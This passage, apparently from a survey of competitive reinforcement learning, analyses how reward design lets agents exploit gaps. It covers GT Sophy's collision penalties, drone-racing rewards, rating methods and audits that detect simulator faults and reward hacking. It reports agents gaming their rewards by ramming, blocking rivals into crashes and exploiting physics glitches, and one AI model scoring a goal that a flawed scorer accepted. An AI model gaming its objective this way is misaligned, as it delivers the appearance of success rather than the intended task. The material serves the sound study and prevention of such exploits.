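When the collision penalty is 2, ramming is the best way to pass. At 30, the car does better to give way than to defend its place, because it is also penalized for collisions that other cars cause. Penalizing only the car at fault avoids this problem, but undetected ramming is still the best choice, and increasing the penalty doesn't change that.

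Any single penalty between about 3.3 and 20 would work here without a fault rule, but a single penalty can fail when some places are worth more than others. If one pass is worth 70 points, ramming remains the better choice until the penalty exceeds about 23, and above about 20 the car already yields in ordinary defence. Song, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, had used one collision weight to balance aggression against safety. Wurman and colleagues found that simply raising the any-collision penalty made the agent very timid on Sarthe.

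Sony AI's solution resembles the last row. It kept a small penalty for any collision and added larger ones for rear-ending and, on Sarthe, for other clear cases of fault. Sony AI credits the small penalty with stopping the agent from finding loopholes. In the example, the small penalty does this only when a pass is worth a modest number of points. Undetected ramming would still be the best choice for a pass worth 70 points.

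### July and October 2021

Sony AI adopted this mixture in the week before the first event, held on July 2, 2021. Four copies of GT Sophy raced four of Japan's best players, and the humans won by 86 points to 70. The agents received two collision penalties and a warning, and the humans received one penalty.

Timidity was a bigger problem than aggression. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes how one agent passed Tomoaki Yamanaka on the last lap at Sarthe, then braked and let him back through. In training, its opponents had been too slow to retake a lost place, so it had little experience of defending its position. The agents also slowed down unnecessarily when a car was 40 to 80 metres ahead, which had also been rare in training. In a separate fault, one car spun after switching mid-corner from its policy for driving alone to its policy for traffic.

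Over the next 111 days, the developers made only small changes to the reward. They replaced the two policies with one larger network, added practice at catching distant cars, and trained better opponents. They also added a test for braking under pressure and discarded policies that failed it.

In the rematch on October 21, GT Sophy won by 104 points to 52 and took the top two places in all three races. Its driving was not clearly cleaner. At Sarthe alone, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These counts are too small to show a trend, but they suggest that GT Sophy's driving mainly became faster and more confident.

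### What the reward left to people

Training opponents affected how GT Sophy drove around other cars as well as its speed. Wurman and colleagues trained agents with the same reward against different opponents, then raced them against the October version. Agents trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those trained with aggressive cars learned to keep away from all other cars and were uncompetitive. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best results for both points and collisions. The same collision penalty can therefore produce reckless or timid driving, depending on how often driving close to another car leads to contact during training.

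People also judged the policies. The developers saved thousands during training, filtered them by lap times and collisions, and had a committee review the rankings and videos. Test drivers then raced against the finalists, and their impressions influenced the final choice. GT Sophy never trained on these judgements, so it could not learn to satisfy them without driving well.

The reward omits some racing etiquette. All three collision terms require contact, so a car receives no collision penalty for blocking a rival or forcing it off the track without touching it. The passing bonus even encourages blocking, because it penalizes losing ground. The reward also does not measure how badly a collision affects the other car, so a bump that spins a rival off the track can carry the same penalty as a harmless one.

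GT Sophy had reached version 3.0 in Gran Turismo 7 by December 2025, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists GT Sophy's current reward for comparison with its own. That reward still combines a fault-based penalty with one for any collision. In the paper's system, one AI model writes candidate rewards from a text description, another compares videos of the resulting drivers, and a person comments on the best one. The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy. The model that compares videos can take over some of the stewards' work because it can process a whole incident, but its judgments of sportsmanship then need checking too.

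Winning cleanly is still difficult for newer agents. The agent in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) drives using camera images and beats a human champion, but it spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did. This happened even though the researchers had deliberately chosen a version with less contact than the worst human result.

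### Drones that race to be first

GT Sophy was trained with only shaping rewards and penalties, and no reward for finishing first. Drone racing also adopted dense rewards, which an agent receives at every step. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) rewarded drones for getting closer to the next gate because lap time alone was too sparse a signal.

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, tested whether competition could make that progress reward unnecessary. Two drones trained against each other in simulation. Each earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. A drone lost 2 points for a crash that ended its race and 0.1 for lesser contact, and it also lost points for rotating fast.

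This reward is sparse, but it covers more than winning. On a six-gate track, a drone that leads throughout earns 110 points a lap before penalties, 60 of them from gates. The gates work like the checkpoints in simulated football. The reward doesn't specify how the drone should fly between gates.

Pasumarti and colleagues compared four policies, trained with sparse or dense rewards and with or without a rival. The dense rewards for training with a rival also included an overtaking bonus. They raced the policies in pairs on two tracks, with and without obstacles, for 50 races per pairing. The policy trained with sparse rewards against a rival won 91.17% of its races on average. Against the policy trained alone with dense rewards, it won all 50 races on the simpler track without obstacles and 42 on the harder one.

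The dense policy trained alone could not complete a lap on either track with obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this to the progress reward, which penalises a drone for moving away from a gate to get round an obstacle. In principle the drone recovers that loss as it moves back towards the gate, but the penalty comes first, so a drone early in training may never discover the route.

Competition mattered as well as the sparse reward. A drone trained alone on that reward completed 98% of its runs on the simpler obstacle track but none on the harder one. The drone trained in competition also flew more cautiously once its rival had crashed and could no longer take the remaining rewards. On the harder track, it then averaged 5.3 metres a second, compared with 5.9 while the rival was still flying.

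The policies ran on real 32-gram drones without further training. On the simpler track, the competitive policy's average speed differed from simulation by 0.43 metres a second, compared with 0.76 for the dense policy trained alone, and it crashed less. It was also the only policy to complete that track with obstacles. Each real pairing raced only three times, and all three races against the dense competitive policy ended in draws. That opponent flew badly and lost to every other policy, but its unfamiliar behaviour made the better drone crash, twice when the better drone had a clear lead. This resembles the simulated runner that fell over when its opponent writhed on the floor, except that nobody had trained this opponent to disrupt its rival.

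Training against opponents also helps small real cars overtake. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) reports an overtaking rate of 87% for a car trained this way, compared with 56% for one trained only to race.

### A block that ends in a crash

In one real race, the leading drone swung wide as it entered a gate, forcing its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the gate frame. Pasumarti and colleagues present the move as evidence of learned strategy. The tactic is emergent, but the reward encourages it. Leading for a lap on the six-gate track earns 80 points more than trailing, so a block that raises the chance of leading by one percentage point is worth 0.8 points, eight times the penalty for a moment of contact. The blocking drone receives no penalty for its rival's crash.

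The main deterrent to collisions is that a drone that crashes loses its future rewards. This discourages collisions that would bring down both drones, but not blocking moves that make only the rival crash.

Blocking can be an explicit objective rather than an emergent tactic. Xi, Liao and Ersal (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing*, gave a simulated car this objective, and the average time a faster opponent needed to overtake it rose from 8.8 to 14.6 seconds. With an explicit objective, the designer at least has a term to weaken if the blocking becomes dangerous.

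### Penalising closeness

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the dense progress reward and added terms for rank, closeness and collisions. A drone earns 1 point per metre of progress, or about 225 over a three-lap race. Being first of four throughout a 16-second race, instead of last, adds only about 6. The closeness penalty starts when another drone is within 20 centimetres:

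penalty = (0.01 × speed + 1) × e^(−7(d − 0.1)/0.1)

where d is the distance in metres. At 20 metres a second the penalty is about 0.04 per step at 15 centimetres and 1.2 at 10 centimetres, where the drones touch. Progress at that speed earns 0.4 per step. A collision usually ends the race for both drones, and both pay a penalty whoever caused it.

The drones trained mostly against their own past versions, with some races against 20 fixed policies, four of which had trained alone and ignored other drones. In simulated races between identical copies, with up to eight drones, the final policies crashed in 23.30% of cases, compared with 77.99% for drones trained alone. The drones trained alone couldn't see their opponents, so drones that had trained together and could see one another are a better comparison. These avoided their training partners well, but when each raced copies of itself, average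 race completion fell to about 60%, compared with roughly 90% for the drones trained against varied opponents.

Geles and colleagues also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The table gives the average share of a race completed before a crash.

| Race | Learned drones | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper | 100% | 53.33% |
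| Three drones against Schaepper | 91.67% | 58.33% |

Schaepper usually trailed and took more risks to catch up. The only contact between his drone and one flown by a learned policy came in a one-on-one race. This shows that the learned policies could race close to a person without many collisions. However, there were only nine mixed races, and the policies received exact positions from a motion-capture system while Schaepper flew by camera.

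When Geles and colleagues lowered the weight of the closeness penalty, which also scales part of the collision penalty, the drones flew faster and were more likely to crash. The penalties therefore contributed to safe behaviour, though the researchers suggest that self-play can produce it without explicit safety constraints. Training against varied opponents taught the drones to anticipate collisions, and the penalties gave them an additional incentive to avoid them.

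### Fewer terms or a price on damage

Sparse rewards have an advantage over GT Sophy's eight-term reward because a drone can't collect a lap bonus by following its rival, and there is no progress formula to get wrong on a new track. Pasumarti's results also suggest that a simple reward can lead to better flying, at least in races between two drones.

The case for penalising collisions is strongest when reckless flying wins races. In Geles and colleagues' mixed simulated races, the drones trained alone crashed far more often than the others but also finished first most often. The researchers acknowledge that such policies may be preferable if only first place counts. Rewarding only wins could therefore favour reckless flying, which has to be prevented in shared airspace.

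A designer could keep the sparse reward and add a penalty when a rival crashes. If the penalty applied only to crashes the trained drone caused, the designer would again have to determine which drone was to blame. A penalty for any nearby crash would be easier to calculate, but the trained drone would then have to keep clear of reckless opponents, which would give them right of way.

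## Detecting and removing exploits across the cases

Exploits are hard to detect because the metrics researchers watch during training mostly measure who is winning, and exploits often help agents win. For example, pushing other cars aside helped GT Sophy win, so race results could not have revealed the problem. Sony AI discovered it through tests against expert drivers.

### What reward and ratings leave out

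In hide-and-seek, the seekers' reward is always the opposite of the hiders', so if both sides improve at the same pace, both reward curves stay flat. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers therefore can't tell from reward whether both sides are improving equally or not at all. A flat curve could also mean that both sides have learned to cheat equally well.

Elo ratings are better at showing progress because they compare an agent with other agents or with its own past versions. But seekers gain rating points from learning to surf on boxes just as they would from learning to search more cleverly. OpenAI also notes in its post on the project that a rising rating doesn't show whether the agents have adapted in a new way or refined something they could already do.

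A single rating can also put agents in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues needed fixed opponents for testing their simulated footballers, so they took ten teams from earlier training runs and had them play a million matches. Three of the teams formed a cycle:

- A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B.
- B won or drew 71.1% of its matches against C.
- C won or drew 65.3% of its matches against A.

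Elo ranked B first with 1084.27 points, C second with 1068.85 and A only fifth with 1016.48. The standard formula turns B's lead over A into a predicted win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−67.79/400)) ≈ 0.60

Liu and colleagues give 62%, but either figure favours the wrong team, since B won only 40.3% of its matches against A.

The percentages for the cycle include draws, so they overstate how dominant each team was. If a draw counts as half a win, A came out ahead of B only if fewer than 19.4% of their matches were draws. Still, the analysis described below gave weight to all three teams, which it would not have done if one had beaten both others.

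One rating per team cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings settle where each agent's average predicted result matches its average actual result. A's rating therefore depended on its matches against all nine other teams, and A could beat B and still finish fifth.

The choice of opponents can inflate an agent's Elo rating, because the rating rises if the tournament includes many copies of an opponent the agent beats. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this can mislead population-based training, which often copies agents. Liu and colleagues used Elo in population-based training to decide which of their 32 agents to replace.

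### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues designed *Nash averaging* so that copies make no difference. It works as follows:

1. Convert each pair's win rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 for an even match, about 4.6 for a 99% win rate and −4.6 for a 1% win rate.
2. Imagine two managers who each choose a mixture of agents and send one out at random. Each manager's payoff is the log-odds that their own agent wins.
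3. Find a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games. The unbeatable mixture gives each agent a weight of one third. Each agent's average log-odds of winning against this mixture are (0 + 4.6 − 4.6) / 3 = 0, so none is better than the others.

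If C is entered twice, a plain average over the four entrants rates A at −1.15, B at 1.15 and both copies of C at 0. B rates highest only because it beats C, which is now counted twice. Nash averaging still gives A and B a third of the weight each and splits the remaining third between the two copies of C, so all the ratings stay at 0.

The weights can jump when a close result changes. If A beats B and B beats C in 80% of games, while C beats A in 55%, A and C each get 47% of the weight and B gets 7%. If A instead wins 55% of its games against C, and its other results barely change, A beats everyone and gets all the weight. Close pairings therefore need a great many matches.

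Nash averaging still uses only results. A hider that always wins by running out of the arena would get all the weight, and every other agent would be rated against it. If every agent uses the same exploit, its effect on the ratings cancels out. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn of "garbage in, garbage out". *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that when the method compares agents across tasks, the ratings may depend on just a few tasks, and a designer can't give important tasks more weight.

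It also covers only two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to more players and to games where interests partly coincide, such as a race between four drones. It rates a strategy by how much a player would lose by switching to it from a stable joint plan. The rating is calculated from the players' payoffs, so if those include a bonus that agents can exploit, it will favor strategies that exploit the bonus.

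A cycle shows someone looking for exploits which matches to watch. A did well against B by doing something B couldn't handle, whether clever or illegitimate. Liu and colleagues published recordings of matches between the three teams. They also used the three as test opponents, weighted by their shares of the mixture. The trained agent with the highest Elo rating among its peers did worse against these opponents than another agent did. The researchers took this as a sign that the top-rated agent's training population had lacked variety.

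### Other ways to look

Counting what agents do can reveal a change that doesn't show in the score. Baker and colleagues tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. When surfing appeared, box movement during the main phase rose slightly, and when the hiders responded, they locked more boxes during preparation. But someone who didn't already know about surfing would be unlikely to recognize it from a slight rise in box movement. The researchers note that total movement doesn't show which direction a box moved. Counterfactual policy divergence is also an indirect measure of behavior.

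Set-piece tests, such as the passing tests for simulated footballers and the blocking tests for real robots, are easier to interpret because the designer knows what a good player should do. But they cover only situations that someone thought to stage, and most exploits in these cases were unexpected.

Training a new opponent against a policy can expose weaknesses without anyone having to predict them. One such opponent made a simulated runner fall over by writhing on the floor in its view. But this test can miss faults in the game itself. If a hider wins every time by leaving the arena, no new seeker can beat it, so the test will find no weakness.

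Watching replays is the most general method, since a person can recognise behaviour that nobody had thought to measure. But it is slow, and it can miss brief faults, such as a bad contact that lasts a single physics step and falls between two frames of video.

Running a policy outside the simulator it was trained in tests whether it depends on that simulator. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers trained walking policies inside neural networks that had learned to predict a robot's motion from recordings. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. In the single-network simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator. The researchers could also have detected the problem before this test, because the failed policies' states and commands in the learned simulators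 were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that worked.

Testing a policy in a second simulator will not reveal a fault that both simulators share, so a real robot is the stronger test. Box surfing, for example, would fail on any robot that has to push against the ground. Neither test will detect a missing rule, because a tactic such as walling an opponent into a corner is physically possible and would also work on a real robot.

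### Automatic audits

Several recent projects check simulated physics automatically. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimuGuard, a tool that records every physics step and flags an object if contact sets it moving faster than gravity or the robot could. It then replays the episode with exactly the same motor commands but changes one setting of the physics engine. If the outcome changes, it depended on that setting.

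In one episode a robot placed a can in a basket, and within one step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second. Zhou and colleagues traced such ejections to a threshold in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. PhysX typically calculated an overlap of about 2 centimetres between the can and the basket wall when they weren't touching, then immediately pushed them apart. When the researchers placed the can in 300 similar positions without a robot, PhysX ejected it in 91% of them and MuJoCo, another physics engine, in 5%.

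On five tasks of this kind, one robot-control model had 40 failures and 19 successes that contained a suspicious contact. When the physics engine separated the objects more slowly, 21 of the failures became successes and 10 of the successes became failures. Those 10 original successes are the closest thing here to exploits, though some were probably luck, as when an ejected can fell back into the basket.

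A person still has to check the flags. Engineers agreed with 37 of 40 flags in the can task, but on two other sets of tasks, only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were correct.

SimuGuard would probably flag a ramp that shot out through a wall in hide-and-seek. It would probably miss box surfing, in which the box speeds up smoothly under a force that the designers gave the agents. Exact replay is also less informative in a contest, because the opponent's recorded moves stay the same, while a real opponent would react as soon as the physics changed.

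In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) look for faults in simulations before any robot trains in them. They had AI coding agents build 25 simulations and other agents audit them. One auditor tried to break each simulation using only actions the robot could legally take, and it found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In a football simulation, for example, pushing the ball into the turf launched it at high speed. The agent that had built the simulation fixed the defect, then repeated the auditor's actions to check the fix.

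Separate audits of the scoring found that the football program counted genuine goals just inside a post as misses, and that in a barcode-scanning task an untouched shelf scored higher than a partly scanned one. After the audits, an AI model controlling a humanoid found that the robot couldn't stay on its feet, so it had the robot kick the ball while falling. The scoring program accepted the resulting goal. An audit can settle whether the goal should have counted only if someone has written down the football rule that applies.

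Comparing software versions is a narrower check, because it can catch faults that a new release introduces but not those present from the start. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) compared 350 pairs of releases of common simulation packages and found no change in the physics. In one chaotic system, a double pendulum, tiny rounding differences grew until two releases seemed to disagree badly. Collisions between jointed bodies can also magnify small differences, so such comparisons are reliable only over the first few steps.

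Other detectors examine behaviour instead of physics. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, applied automatic detectors for six kinds of reward hacking to 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, some of them in MuJoCo. Their countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests. Shihab and colleagues expect smaller reductions in practice, partly because false alarms cause problems and agents adapt to the detectors.

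### The exploits side by side

"Watching play" in the table means that the behaviour was easy to see in a match, not that there is a record of how the designers first noticed it. Baker and colleagues, for instance, say that surfing surprised them but not whether they discovered it from a replay or a statistic.

| Case | What was specified | What the agents did | Gap | How it was found | What was changed |
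|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early football agent | Bonus for each touch | Vibrated against the ball | Reward | Watching play | Potential-based shaping proposed |
| Sims's creatures | Being nearer the cube | Toppled onto it | Rules | Watching play | Taller bodies started further back |
| Sumo | Permanent bonus for standing | Stood without attacking | Reward | Comparison with a fading bonus | Bonus faded out |
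| You Shall Not Pass | Stopping the runner | Writhed until it fell | None of the three | New opponent | Runner retrained |
| Evolved spiders | Reaching the far line | Jumped over the opponent | Rules | Watching play | Warm-up close to the ground |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying unseen | Ran away behind a box | Rules | Watching play | Penalty and outer walls |
| Hide-and-seek | Seeing the hiders | Surfed on boxes | Physics | Watching play | Nothing |
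| Hide-and-seek | Staying unseen | Pushed ramps through walls | Physics | Watching play | No fix recorded for the main game |
| Food protection | Keeping seekers off food | Walled seekers into a corner | Rules | Watching play | Wall penalty varied, without success |
| Net-carrying drones | Avoiding capture | Hid beside walls | Rules | Watching play | Penalty zone for the evader |
| Small humanoids | Goals only | Rolled to the ball | Rules | Training without separate skills | Skills taught first |
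| Small humanoids | Goals and speed | Leaned and stamped | Physics | Falls and broken gears | Posture and knee terms |
| Robot dogs | Goals, with the opponent kept off the ball | Blocked the defender's path | Rules | Watching play | Nothing |
| GT Sophy | Penalty for contact at fault | Pushed cars aside | Rules | Expert drivers | Small penalty for any contact |
| Drone racing | Leading through gates | Forced a rival into a gate | Rules | Real race | Nothing |
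| Task-designing adversary | Widening two learners' score gap | Apparently hindered only one | Rules | Failed training | No fix recorded |

Ten of the 16 entries result from a missing rule, which suggests that better physics simulation would leave many exploits in place. The sample is not representative, though, because researchers publish the cases that amuse or surprise them.

### What the remedies cost

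Closing off the environment is simple and reliable, but agents can use each new wall. Outer walls stopped hiders from running away, but also let them push ramps through the walls and, in the food game, trap the seekers in a corner. The drone arena's walls gave the evader somewhere to hide, and the penalty zone that stopped this also left it much less room for ordinary dodging.

A penalty does not change the environment, but it can suppress good play along with bad, as it did when GT Sophy lost reward for every collision. A penalty can also change how agents carry out an exploit without removing it, as the wall penalties did in the food game.

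Randomising the simulator removes only tricks that depend on the conditions it varies, so it did not prevent box surfing. Too much variation can also stop agents from learning at all, as happened with the simulated kicker.

Restricting movement to what a network has learned from human recordings rules out many strange motions in advance, but also useful ones, probably including the small humanoid's fast pivot on the corner of one foot. It also narrows the range of opponents an agent meets in training, as with the boxing robots.

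Training against a wider pool of opponents preserves the full range of movement and corrects weaknesses that a single training partner would not expose. It takes more computing and can weaken play against familiar opponents. The simulated runner played worse against familiar opponents after retraining, and a new attacker then beat it by tripping it, which is the clearest case here of a fix leading to a new way to win. A wider pool does not help against an exploit that beats every opponent, because selection will spread the exploit through the pool.

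Forbidding contact eliminates fouls, but in Liu and colleagues' football it also eliminated shielding and blocking. The robot dogs' safety check was a milder form of this rule that protected the hardware but may have made obstruction more effective.

Developers can fix a fault in the physics engine with almost no loss of performance if they find its cause. Zhou and colleagues first limited how fast PhysX separates overlapping objects. With that limit on throughout, the control model's success rate on one basket task fell from 90% to 50%. They then corrected the collision threshold, which removed the false contacts on the five container tasks and raised successes from 89 to 98 out of 100. On 39 other tasks, the model succeeded 719 times out of 780, compared with 721 before the correction.

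Few of the competitive studies tested their fixes this thoroughly. OpenAI did not publish a version of hide-and-seek in which agents had to push against the ground to move, so nobody knows what the seekers would have tried instead of surfing. There is also no record of whether the evolved spiders would have rediscovered the jump in a longer run, or whether drones that were kept away from the walls found another place to hide.
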